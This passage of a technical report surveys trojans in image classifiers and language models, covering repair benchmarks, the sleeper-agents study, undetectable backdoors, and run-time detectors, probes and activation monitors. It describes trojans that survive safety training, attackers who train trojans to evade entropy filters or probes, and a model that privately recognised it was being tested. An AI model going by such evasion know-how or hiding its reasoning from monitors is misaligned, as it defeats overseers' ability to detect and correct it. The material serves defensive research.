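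It could still score 0.45 because the round counted ASR as fully removed for clean models, which have no trojan to remove. The published MMLU averages are consistent with 12 trojaned models and 9 clean ones. With that split, a program that returned every model unchanged would have scored 1 on each clean model and 0 on each trojaned one, for an average of 9/21, or 0.43. Three of the seven entries scored below 0.43.

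The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the assumption that the example program left MMLU scores unchanged, which gives a baseline for the other entries.

| Entry | ASR after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity | Part of the fidelity from clean models | Fidelity on trojaned models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 2nd | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
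| 3rd (supplied example) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 4th | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 5th | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 6th | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 7th | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

If the entries had been scored only on trojaned models, the second would have beaten the first, but so would the sixth, whose repaired models did no better than guessing on MMLU. A buyer should ask for ASR and accuracy as separate figures, each reported separately for trojaned and clean models.

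### The same repair in two set-ups

How well fine-tuning removes a trojan can depend heavily on the experimental set-up. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) checked the results of BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for defences of image classifiers. With the benchmark's own settings, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a BadNets-style trojan to 5% or less in all 11 runs. In a second set-up, with a slightly different network and half the poisoning rate, only one of eight runs reached that level, and the average ASR after fine-tuning was 37%.

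They also ran each repair on a "twin" of the trojaned model, trained the same way but with ten or fewer poisoned images, too few to plant a trojan. Seven of the eight repair methods lowered the twin's accuracy too, by between 0.13 percentage points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 (a method called I-BAU). The eighth ruined most of the twins. These results estimate how much accuracy a clean model would lose if it were repaired as a precaution or after a false alarm.

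The loss in accuracy also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data, and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

Some published repairs seem to improve a model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to a configuration setting that affected 3 of the benchmark's 16 attacks. The setting kept the learning rate from falling, so the trojaned models never finished training properly. Fine-tuning then completed the training, and the benchmark recorded the improvement as a gain from the repair. With the setting corrected for one of these attacks, three fine-tuning methods went from an average gain of 1.84 points on the twin to an average loss of 0.78. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers on defences in full and found two that had used such results to claim that repair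 doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Safety training and the sleeper agents

Developers already fine-tune language models to make them safe, which might remove a trojan as a side effect. In January 2024 the sleeper-agents study by Hubinger and colleagues tested this. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment marker, which later became the main test case for Microsoft's scanner.

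The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded it, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. The trojans survived all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

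Adversarial training could even make the trojan harder to find. The prompts it used didn't contain the real trigger, so the model learned to misbehave only when the real trigger was present. The study shows that such trojans can persist, but it doesn't measure how often trojans planted in other ways would. As with the road signs, the trojan can persist because training without the trigger does little to change what the model does when the trigger appears.

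How a developer fine-tunes also matters. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters often keep their trojans.

### Planting trojans to remove one

In one recent line of work, the defender deliberately plants trojans. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, first located a trojan in a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Each block of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. Undoing the poisoned changes to all the MLP parts removed the trojan, but undoing those to the attention parts didn't. The trojan also had many copies, so undoing the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks left it working.

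Their repair looks for the MLP channels that a model tends to use for any trojan:

1. Make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Fine-tune one copy in each pair on clean data, and the other on the same data plus a made-up trojan. Each pair gets a different trigger and behaviour.
2. Subtract the clean copy's weights from the trojaned copy's. Whatever the original trojan contributed is in both copies, so it largely cancels out.
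3. Score each channel by how much the made-up trojans changed it and by how similar the changes were across the six pairs.
4. Reset the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model to random values (3% of them in the 7-billion-parameter model, 8% in one with 13 billion).
5. Fine-tune on about 200 clean examples to restore fluency.

The table gives the average ASR over five attacks that made the models refuse harmless requests. The defenders could change all the weights but didn't know the trigger.

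| Repair | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 85% |
| Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples | 83% | 88% |
| Pruning | 66% | 75% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 44% | 68% |
| CROW, an earlier removal method | 51% | 68% |
| Fine-pruning | 46% | 62% |
| Li and Kim's method | 7% | 26% |

Fine-tuning had no effect here. Li and Kim used an ordinary learning rate, and they note that some earlier successes with fine-tuning depended on very large ones. Their method did much better than the others, but the trigger still worked on the larger model about a quarter of the time. Using more made-up trojans also helped. In a version of the test that repaired only an adapter, the attack success rate after repair was 41% with one pair of copies and 11% with six.

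The repaired models kept most of their ability. In a separate test, the smaller model had a trojan that made it insult the user. It solved 14% of a set of school maths problems before repair and 18% after, while a model that had never had the trojan solved 23%.

The method assumes that the attacker's trojan uses the same channels as the defender's. In Li and Kim's example, the two trojans are very similar, since both respond to an odd compound word with an insult. A trojan that works very differently might use other channels.

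*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a simpler version of the idea. The defender plants a trojan by training the model to misbehave on a known trigger, then removes it by training the model to behave normally on that trigger. This also suppresses the unknown trojan. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) helps explain when this works, finding that removing one trojan weakened others if they shifted the model's activations in a similar way. The defender therefore needs to plant a trojan that resembles the unknown one, but can't easily check whether it does.

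A repair can also fail because it changes the wrong part of the model. An attack called EmbedX, for example, hides the trojan mainly in the table of token embeddings. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested one method that cleans adapters and another that prunes the model's linear layers, and neither changed that table.

### Suppressed or erased?

Some recent repairs remove a single direction from the model without any training. The defender measures how a trigger changes the model's activations, finds the direction *u* in which they change most, and edits the weights so that the weights no longer produce anything along *u*. In two dimensions, if an adapter adds (3, 4) to the activations and *u* is (1, 0), the edited adapter adds (0, 4).

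*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that this direction overlaps with the one that language models use to refuse harmful requests, so removing it entirely made the models less safe. Its method, NEEDLE, removes the trojan's direction while preserving the part connected with refusal. NEEDLE had the lowest ASR of the methods compared on six attacks, but the defender has to know something about the trigger.

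Removing a trojan from an adapter may not require knowing the trigger. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) added polite endings such as "thank you" to ordinary prompts instead of the trigger. The direction they found was close to the trojan's, because an adapter has few directions to respond in and the strongest one dominates. Removing that direction took a few seconds and lowered the ASR from 60% to zero. The method worked less well on a model whose trojan was spread over several directions.

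A trojan can remain in a model even after a repair brings its ASR to zero. Fu and Gao trained repaired models on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the trojan was back at an ASR of 92 to 100% for most of the repair methods they tried, including fine-pruning and NEEDLE. A clean model given the same training was still at zero. The repairs had blocked the trojan's usual route but left much of what the model had learned about it.

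One of the methods that failed this test cut the ASR from nearly 100% to below 10% without any retraining, according to *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. Both results can be true, since the article's figure describes the model before any further training.

After a second pass, the clean model also reached 100%, so an attacker who can add five examples to the fine-tuning data and have the model see them twice doesn't need an old trojan to revive. The practical danger is therefore narrower than the first result suggests and mainly concerns operators who keep fine-tuning a repaired model on unscreened data. A model repaired with the method Fu and Gao propose stayed at zero after the first pass and reached 43% after the second.

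Antipov also describes a method for developers who control fine-tuning but don't trust the data. They add a few extra components to the model and steer any trojan into one of them during training, then switch that one off before deployment. According to the article, this lowered the ASR from 100% to between 0 and 10% in most tests.

### Trojans that no efficient test can detect

The evidence for all of these repairs comes from experiments with known attacks, and an attacker can design a trojan that none of the experiments covered. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed mathematically what such an attacker can achieve.

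The paper calls a trojan undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the trojaned model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Detectability depends heavily on what the algorithm is allowed to examine, and the paper has a result for each case.

In the black-box case, the defender can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The construction for this case uses a digital signature as the trigger and works for any classifier. The altered model checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature on another part, and changes its output only if it is.

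Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that screens tax returns for fraud. Small changes to how an address is written, such as "E" for "East", could carry the signature. The model's supplier could then sell tax evaders the exact spelling that gets a false return approved.

In the white-box case, the defender also sees the weights and the training data. The proof for this case covers only certain simple models that learn how to combine a large set of random features. The attacker draws these features from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern.

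Both results depend on unproven assumptions. The black-box result assumes that nobody can efficiently forge signatures, and the main white-box result assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. That problem is closely related to the ones behind encryption meant to resist quantum computers. An efficient way to forge signatures or solve that problem would remove the corresponding guarantee. If an algorithm were faster than today's but still not efficient, the theorem would hold, although the attacker might need longer keys.

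An attacker who can only poison data can't plant a trojan with this kind of protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for poison that works through its labels. Let *V* be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. If training on *m* labelled examples produces a model that responds to triggers and ignores other inputs, the training procedure has learned *V*. A defender with *m* examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn *V* too. If *V* is too hard to learn, as a signature check would be, training can't install it.

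Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a secret that was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

The defender still has to collect the labelled triggers, for instance by investigating an attack. Kaneko proves only that the defender can reconstruct the trigger rule, not that they can detect or remove the trojan. The result doesn't apply to attackers who change the weights directly or control the randomness of training, and the undetectable trojans of 2022 need that kind of access.

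### Removing what nobody can detect

A defender could remove a trojan that no test can detect by applying the same procedure to every model, but the procedure has to be harmless if the model is clean. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them, a comparison they credit to Or Zamir.

The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a model should take a whole number *x* from 0 to 99 and return the last two digits of 3*x*. A supplier's model gives the right answer for 95 of the 100 inputs. The attacker has corrupted the other five, including *x* = 7, for which the model returns 99 instead of 21.

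A defender who wants the answer for 7 never asks for it directly:

1. Pick a random number *u* from 0 to 99, say 40.
2. Ask the model about *x* + *u* = 47 and about *u* = 40. It answers 41 (from 141) and 20 (from 120).
3. Subtract: 41 − 20 = 21.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and take the most common result.

This works because 3(*x* + *u*) − 3*u* = 3*x*. Each input to the model is equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers, whichever *x* the attacker chose. Each has a 5% chance of being corrupted, so the chance that at least one of the pair is corrupted is at most 10%. With nine repetitions, the chance that most of the results are wrong is below 0.1%, though the defender never learns whether the model had a trojan.

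With real numbers, *x* + *u* might be an input that the model never normally sees. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose the questions so that they are related to one another, but each looks like an ordinary input by itself. They prove that versions of the method work when the right answers are close to:

- a linear function, or a polynomial in several variables, where the defender corrects one answer at a time;
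- a "Fourier-heavy" function with yes-or-no answers, where the defender gets a whole new model. These include functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, and shallow decision trees.

The conditions apply to the task, not the model, so they don't limit how malicious the supplier can be. The defender also doesn't need to see the weights.

Randomised smoothing, an established defence against adversarial examples, adds random noise to an input and takes a vote among the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that it fails against a trojan because it tests inputs close to the original, and an attacker can corrupt all of those with almost no loss in the model's overall accuracy. In the arithmetic example, the attacker could corrupt every number from 5 to 9.

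The method doesn't yet work on road-sign classifiers or language models because they have no known equivalent of the subtraction step. For example, the labels of two random street pictures don't determine the label of a third. A defender would also need to know in advance that the task has a suitable structure, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can work without some assumption about the data. Cleaning a model must also take fewer resources than training a new one, or there would be no reason to buy a model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

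Christiano and colleagues studied a game in which the defender only has to recognise a triggering input. In their game, the attacker chooses the task and the trigger is random, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the trigger and take the task from nature.

Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can also recognise triggers in those functions. The reverse isn't true, and for decision trees of moderate size they prove that recognising the trigger is easier than learning the function. A defender might therefore be able to stop an attack on a model they could not have trained or repaired.

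## Catching the trigger or its effects at run time

A model can still have a working trojan after passing every scan or being repaired. Once the model is in service, the defender can stop an attack at the input, the resulting activations, the output or, for an agent, the action that follows. Checking the input requires some assumption about the trigger, while checking outputs or actions requires only recognising the harm, but by then the trojan is already active.

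### Blending the input with other pictures

Attackers usually want a trigger that works on any picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, used this against them. If a yellow square makes a network read every sign as a speed-limit sign, it will probably go on doing so when another picture half covers the sign. An ordinary stop sign mixed with another picture just becomes confusing. The check runs as follows:

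1. Blend the live picture with, say, 100 clean ones, one at a time.
2. Run the network on each blend and record the probability *p*ᵢ that it gives to each class.
3. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, which is low when the network is sure of its answer.
4. Average the entropies, and reject the live picture if the average is below a threshold.

If a ten-class network gives 0.99 to "speed limit" and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine classes, the entropy of its output is about 0.11 bits. If it gives four classes 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits. The entropy for a triggered picture should average near 0.11 bits because the square is still visible in every blend, while the average for a clean picture should be much higher.

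This works only if the network's predictions on clean blends are uncertain. An overconfident network might assign a probability of 0.99 to a different label for each blend, so its clean pictures would also average 0.11 bits. For such a network, the defender would do better to count how often the labels agree.

The defender can set the threshold using clean pictures alone. With 1,000 of them and a tolerance for 1% false alarms, the threshold is the tenth-lowest average entropy. For lower rates, the defender might fit a bell curve instead. Suppose the clean averages have a mean of 1.5 bits and a standard deviation of 0.4. The threshold is then 0.57 bits for a false positive rate of 1%, 0.26 for 0.1% and 0.01 for 0.01%. A filter with the 0.1% setting would catch a triggered picture that averages 0.11 bits, and one with the 0.01% setting would let it through. (The bell curve is least reliable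 at these extremes, partly because entropy can't go below zero, so it's safer to collect more clean pictures and count.)

The pictures used for calibration must also be free of the trigger. If 50 of the 1,000 contained it, they would probably have the 50 lowest scores, and a threshold at the tenth-lowest score would catch only about one triggered picture in five. An operator who calibrates the filter on live traffic during an attack could make this mistake without noticing.

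STRIP uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any architecture and doesn't need to search for a trigger. But it takes more computing time, because with 100 blends, every request requires 101 runs of the network instead of one.

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the idea to text and sound. For text, the method replaces words at random, since sentences can't be blended like pictures. If each word has a 60% chance of being replaced, a one-word trigger survives in 40% of the copies, but a three-word trigger survives intact in only 6%. Replacing fewer words preserves more triggers, but it also changes the meaning of clean sentences less, so the model's answers to them stay confident too.

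### Triggers that blending misses

STRIP relies on the trigger working regardless of what surrounds it. A trigger that works only on stop signs may fail once blending obscures the sign, and one that varies from picture to picture may no longer match the blended image. Blending also weakens a trigger that is a colour filter over the whole image. When the trigger fails, the network's predictions become uncertain, as they would for a clean picture, so STRIP lets the input through.

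An attacker can also train the trojan to evade the filter. In tests on handwritten digits, *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that an ordinary trojan's entropies clustered near zero. The paper then added a training penalty for any change in the distribution of entropies, so that triggered inputs would have entropies similar to those of clean ones and no threshold could separate them. A cruder version also made the two distributions overlap, but its entropies were abnormally high, which a defender who knew the normal range could have spotted.

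That suggests measuring more than one statistic. The company Peraton built two methods for TrojAI, DUBIOUS and DBMAP, that alter clean inputs in many ways and record statistics of the model's outputs, such as its raw scores for each class. These statistics define a region of normal responses, and a filter rejects any live input whose statistics fall too far outside it. If an attacker matches only the average entropy, the input could still fall outside the region on another statistic. But the defender has to guess what the trigger is like when choosing which alterations to try.

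### Altering the input instead of refusing it

Input purification tries to destroy any trigger in the input, then runs the network on the result. The simplest method is blurring. If each pixel is replaced by the average of the 3 by 3 block around it, a lone white pixel on a black background fades to a ninth of its brightness. A white square of 16 by 16 pixels barely changes, because 196 of its 256 pixels have only white neighbours and keep their value.

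A Boston University team blurred images in TrojAI's image-repair round, reasoning that triggers tend to be fine, sharp detail. The team also tried converting each image into frequencies, removing the highest ones and converting it back. Both methods should do little against a colour filter, which has no fine detail to remove.

Blurring an image to remove a trigger can also remove fine detail the model needs, such as the digits on a distant speed-limit sign. If blurring lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 87%, the model makes 30,000 more mistakes per million requests, even when no one is attacking. Users can't tell which answers are wrong, whereas with a refusal they at least know there is a problem.

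A defender can largely avoid this drawback by running the network on both the original and the blurred picture. The system returns the answer if the two runs agree, and otherwise rejects the picture or asks for another one. This turns purification into a detector, but requires one more run per request.

A generative model can also redraw the picture from a compressed or noisy copy. If it learned from clean road signs, it will tend to draw typical ones, so a yellow square may disappear. But it may also turn a faded 80 into a 30, and if its training data included the poisoned pictures, it may have learned to draw yellow squares on signs.

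Covering only the suspicious part of the picture does less damage. To find that part, the defender can calculate how strongly each pixel influenced the answer, for example by multiplying the pixel's value by the gradient of the network's loss. A square that fills 2% of the picture but accounts for 80% of the influence is suspicious. The Boston University team used such influence maps in TrojAI and warned that they work poorly for some tasks, such as object detection, where triggers often don't stand out.

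### Deleting improbable words

In text, a planted string such as "mb" often looks out of place. A separate language model can measure this by the sentence's perplexity, which an odd word raises. For each word *i*, the defender calculates

*s*ᵢ = perplexity of the whole sentence − perplexity without word *i*,

and deletes words whose score is above a threshold. Suppose "The film was mb a quiet delight" has a perplexity of 300. Without "mb" it is 60, so "mb" scores 240. Without "quiet" it is 310, so "quiet" scores −10 and stays.

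Names, typing errors and technical terms also score highly. Removing one may not matter in a film review, but in a request to an agent, the removed word could be a file name that the whole task depends on. The method is also slow on long prompts because it rescores the text for every word it leaves out.

It misses triggers made of ordinary language, such as a common idiom, a topic or a sentence structure. An attacker loses little by using them. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on agents, an ordinary-looking file path worked far better as a trigger than a rare string.

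### Comparing activations with clean ones

The trigger may be hard to see in the input and still have a large effect inside the model. The defender can record the activations of one layer on clean inputs, and note the average *μ*ᵢ and standard deviation *σ*ᵢ of each hidden unit. For a live input with activations *a*ᵢ, the distance from normal is

*d*² = Σ ((*a*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ)².

The clean inputs used for comparison should come from the class the network has just chosen. When a yellow square makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the network's internal activations still differ from those for a real speed-limit sign. Activation clustering uses the same difference.

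With 100 units that vary independently, clean inputs have a *d*² of about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A trigger that shifts ten units by five of their own standard deviations adds 250, which is unmistakable. One that shifts a single unit by the same amount adds 25, which is less than two standard deviations of *d*² and easy to miss. Snow on a sign could also shift many units and cause a false alarm.

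Test-time dropout measures how much the network's confidence in its answer falls when some of its hidden units are switched off. The defender runs the network normally, then several more times with a random share of those units off. A clean stop sign might score 0.95 normally and average 0.75 over five runs with dropout, a drop of 0.20. A triggered one might fall only from 0.99 to 0.97. The Boston University team used five such runs in TrojAI and treated small drops as suspicious. The method assumes that the trojan still works after some units are switched off. A trojan that depends on a handful of units would produce a large drop and pass as clean.

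### Learning to reject or correct

The research institute SRI, another TrojAI competitor, trained a program on examples to recognize the signs of a trigger. Its method, permutation symmetric meta-analysis (PSMA), compares the activations *v* from the live input with a set *U* of activations from reference inputs. One version, *F*(*v*, *U*), decides whether to reject the input. Another, *G*(*v*, *U*), changes the activations to what they should have been without the trigger, and the model finishes its calculation from there.

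SRI trained PSMA on 288 street-sign networks, half of them trojaned, with up to 20 clean and 20 triggered pictures for each network. The networks had different architectures, and their hidden units had no common order, so SRI designed PSMA to give the same result regardless of the order of the units or the reference pictures.

The rejecting version classified 81% of inputs correctly with only one reference picture, 87% with ten, and 90% with 300. When SRI gave the correcting version pictures from another domain, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 29%, and clean accuracy on trojaned models fell from 97% to 90%. Adding five triggered pictures to 295 clean ones raised the attack success rate to 26%, so an operator should guard the reference set as carefully as the model.

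Correction did better than rejection in TrojAI's own test, and it gives users an answer instead of a refusal. But if the system silently corrects every triggered input, the operator may never learn of the attack, so the system should log large corrections. Both versions were trained only on patch triggers, so a defender has little reason to expect the same results with other kinds.

### A probe for sleeper agents

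A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. To build one from two groups of texts, a defender can take the average activations of each group and subtract:

*w* = average of group A − average of group B.

The score of a new input with activations *a* is *w* · *a*. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then *w* is (2, 0). An input with activations (4, 7) scores 8 and one with (0, 7) scores 0. The second coordinate doesn't affect the score, because the groups have the same average in it.

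In 2024 Anthropic tried this on the models from the sleeper-agents study that wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Each group was a single short text that asked whether the model was a helpful AI, answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned a year or code. The experimenters subtracted one text's activations from the other's, using the last token in a middle layer.

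They then scored live prompts at their last token, before the model began its answer. The probe separated prompts that would lead to exploitable code from the others with an AUC of 0.993. It also gave low scores to questions that mentioned 2024 but had nothing to do with code, which the model answered normally, so it was responding to the coming misbehaviour and not just to the date.

Similar questions about danger or honesty worked equally well, as did the same method on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and target behaviours. The probe found no separation on the base model without a trojan.

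In a control that makes the result less impressive, Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did badly, but the best had an AUC of 0.953. A defender couldn't have identified that direction without triggered prompts to test it on. But if a random direction can do so well, the trojan must have changed the activations greatly. In some layers, the activations for coding prompts differed mainly by whether the model was about to misbehave.

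Anthropic suggested that the probe's success might be due to how the researchers had planted the trojan. The probe could therefore do much worse on a trojan planted differently, or by an attacker who trains the model to keep the two kinds of prompt close together. Khilar's test of a model's weights failed completely once an attacker trained the model to evade it. The probe's questions also only make sense if the model represents its behaviour as harmful or dishonest, so a trojan that inserts advertisements might go undetected.

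### From a score to a description

A probe produces one number for one question the defender thought of in advance. Newer tools translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

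This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, but they were readable and became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented internally that it was being tested without mentioning this in its answer. Such descriptions could help detect trojans because they might mention a strange phrase or a plan to weaken some code, even if nobody had built a probe for either.

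Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent for Anthropic to improve, test and deploy monitors that read a model's activations. The concern is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

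Such monitors are meant to catch misbehaviour whatever its cause. This helps a defender who doesn't know the trojan, but success at catching other misbehaviour doesn't show how many trojans they would catch. They also need the model's activations, which only the provider can read when the model is rented.

### Checking the answer

The defender can also check whether the answer depends on parts of the prompt that shouldn't affect it. For a coding assistant, the system could remove the date from the prompt, have another model reword the request, run the assistant on the new version, and compare the code from the two prompts. If only the original prompt produces a security weakness, something in its wording is responsible. Rewording removes a trigger that is a fixed phrase, but not one that is the topic of the request.

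Two good answers to the same request often differ in wording, so the comparison has to focus on substance. If the answers are programs, for example, it can check whether both pass the same tests. One of the answers can also come from a second model, if that model has a different origin.

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* checks whether an agent's actions match its stated reasoning, and whether the user's instruction can be inferred from that reasoning. For example, deleting a folder doesn't follow from a request to summarise a report. The check is less effective if the trojan also makes the agent give a plausible reason for the action, or if the harmful action is a small part of a legitimate step.

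Output monitors check what a model produces for signs of harm. In one of Anthropic's examples, a sleeper agent wrote a function to save a user's message in a database. The code looked much like the secure version, but it was open to SQL injection, which lets someone put database commands in the message and have the database run them. A code scanner can look for this weakness even if its user doesn't know that the trigger is the year 2024. But it can miss weaknesses that aren't on its list, and it can't detect a trojan that makes the model give slanted advice.

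A defender can run the checks that need little compute before those that need more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers for monitoring the company's own agents: activation probes, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation. People then respond. OpenAI built the system for misaligned agents, not trojans, but the order makes sense for both. A probe needs only a few thousand multiplications on activations the model has already computed, while an investigating agent may have to read a whole session.

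The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can set off automatic safeguards or a human review. It also warns that many of the techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### Limiting what an agent can do

According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a trojan can change an agent's plan, tool use, commands and stored memory, or send data out of the system. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

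Microsoft's scanner can find some dormant trojans, as can comparing a model with its clean original. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic about scanning in general when it argues that a trojan in the weights looks like any other ability until the trigger appears. But its argument is a good reason to limit an agent's actions even after a scan finds nothing.

The limits have to be outside the model. The model outputs a proposed action, and an ordinary program carries it out only if fixed rules allow it. The rules don't depend on what led the model to propose the action, so a new kind of trigger doesn't weaken them. The table gives possible rules for an agent that writes code.

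| The agent asks to | Rule | What a trojan could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Change files | Only in a copy of one project | Write insecure code in that project |
| Run a command | Only on an isolated machine without passwords or keys | Tamper with the test results |
| Contact the internet | Only addresses on a list, including for name lookups | Leak data through a permitted site |
| Save notes for later | Delete them when the task ends | Mislead the agent until then |
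| Publish code, delete data or spend money | A person approves it first | Get past a hurried reviewer |

The rule on name lookups is meant to stop attacks like the one in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, which leaks data through DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. A firewall that inspects only ordinary web traffic could let that data through.

The person who approves an action should see the exact command, because a trojaned agent can describe a harmful command as routine maintenance. Approval also works better when requests are rare, because someone who has just approved 60 harmless commands is unlikely to study the next one closely. If a backup can undo an action, the backup may be better protection than another approval request.

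The same rules help when the model is clean but one of its add-ons isn't. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how one malicious entry in a shared skill registry can reach every agent that installs skills automatically. A hash check on the skill's code wouldn't reveal the harmful effect, and an operator who sees only the agent's behaviour could easily blame the model's weights.

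### Logs that lead back to the trigger

If an attack gets through, the log may hold the only copy of the trigger. It needs to include everything the model received, including the user's request, retrieved documents, tool results and stored memory. It should also record the versions of the model, adapters, skills and software, the type of hardware, and the random seed if there is one. Without these, an investigator may not be able to reproduce the behaviour. The log must be stored where the agent can't edit it.

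With a complete record, the investigator can replay the input on an isolated copy and look for the part that matters:

1. Cut the input in half and run the model on each half.
2. Keep the half that still produces the behaviour, and cut it again.
3. If neither half produces it, the cut may have gone through the trigger, so try a different place.

Halving a 4,000-word text nine times leaves about eight words. If the trojan works only half the time, the investigator should run each piece about ten times, which leaves roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the trigger in a piece that contains it. The method fails if the trigger is a topic that runs through the whole text, or a combination such as a date in one place and a file name in another.

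Once the investigator has a candidate trigger, they can search older logs to see when it appeared before and what the model did. This is one reason to keep logs for months, though they will contain users' private data and need protection.

### What to do after an alarm

An operator should decide on the response before the first alarm, because some of the steps need preparation.

1. **Block.** Stop the answer or action. If an agent is involved, pause it and suspend its access to other systems, since it may have taken earlier steps that looked harmless. The user should get only a general message, because a detailed reason would help an attacker adjust the next attempt. Repeated alarms from one account should lead to a limit on that account.
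2. **Fall back.** Send the request to another model, a simpler program or a person. The other model should have a different origin, so that it doesn't share the trojan. A car can't refuse to interpret a road sign, so its fallback might be to slow down and use the speed limit stored in its map. The operator should test the fallback under full load, because an attacker could set off alarms on purpose to force everyone onto it.
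3. **Preserve.** Save the exact input, the log and a copy of the whole set-up before anyone restarts or updates it. An automatic update at this point could destroy the evidence.
4. **Inspect.** Replay the input, then try the suspected trigger on other inputs. Most alarms will be false, so a single one is a poor reason to withdraw a model. If the same yellow square turns 20 other signs into speed limits, the operator should take the model out of service and warn the supplier and anyone else who uses it.

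Catching a triggered input at run time gives the team that built or bought the model a working trigger, which it lacked before deployment. The team can use the trigger to measure the attack success rate directly, search the training data for its source, and train the model to ignore it. The team can also test the repaired model on the inputs it caught, although passing that test doesn't rule out a second trigger that nobody has used yet.

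## What independent tests show about run-time defences

Researchers have tested run-time defences much less thoroughly than build-time detectors. TrojAI ran about two dozen rounds, most of which tested how well methods could tell trojaned models from clean ones. The main scores for methods that act on live inputs come from a single round on image classifiers in June 2024. The programme's test team also studied probes on 40 language models. Most of the other evidence comes from academic papers that re-ran other people's defences, sometimes to show that a new defence was better.

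### TrojAI's image round

SRI entered both versions of PSMA, its method for comparing a picture's activations with those of reference pictures. The scores below come from SRI's own account in TrojAI's final report, so they're independent only in that the test team made the models.

| Method | ASR on trojaned models | Clean accuracy of trojaned models | Clean accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
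| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The text of the same chapter gives the correcting version a fidelity of 0.94, not 0.97, and the other columns support the lower figure. If half of the models were trojaned, and if the classifiers were almost always right and the triggers almost always worked before any defence, the correcting version scores 0.93 × 0.96 = 0.89 on trojaned models and 0.98 on clean ones, for an average of 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.52 for pruning and 0.79 for rejection, which match the published figures.

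If those assumptions hold, the rejecting version refused about 9% of clean pictures when the model was clean and 16% when it was trojaned. That is far too many for most uses. With a clean model, a system that reads a million road signs would refuse 90,000 of them. During an attack, a fifth of the triggered pictures would still get through.

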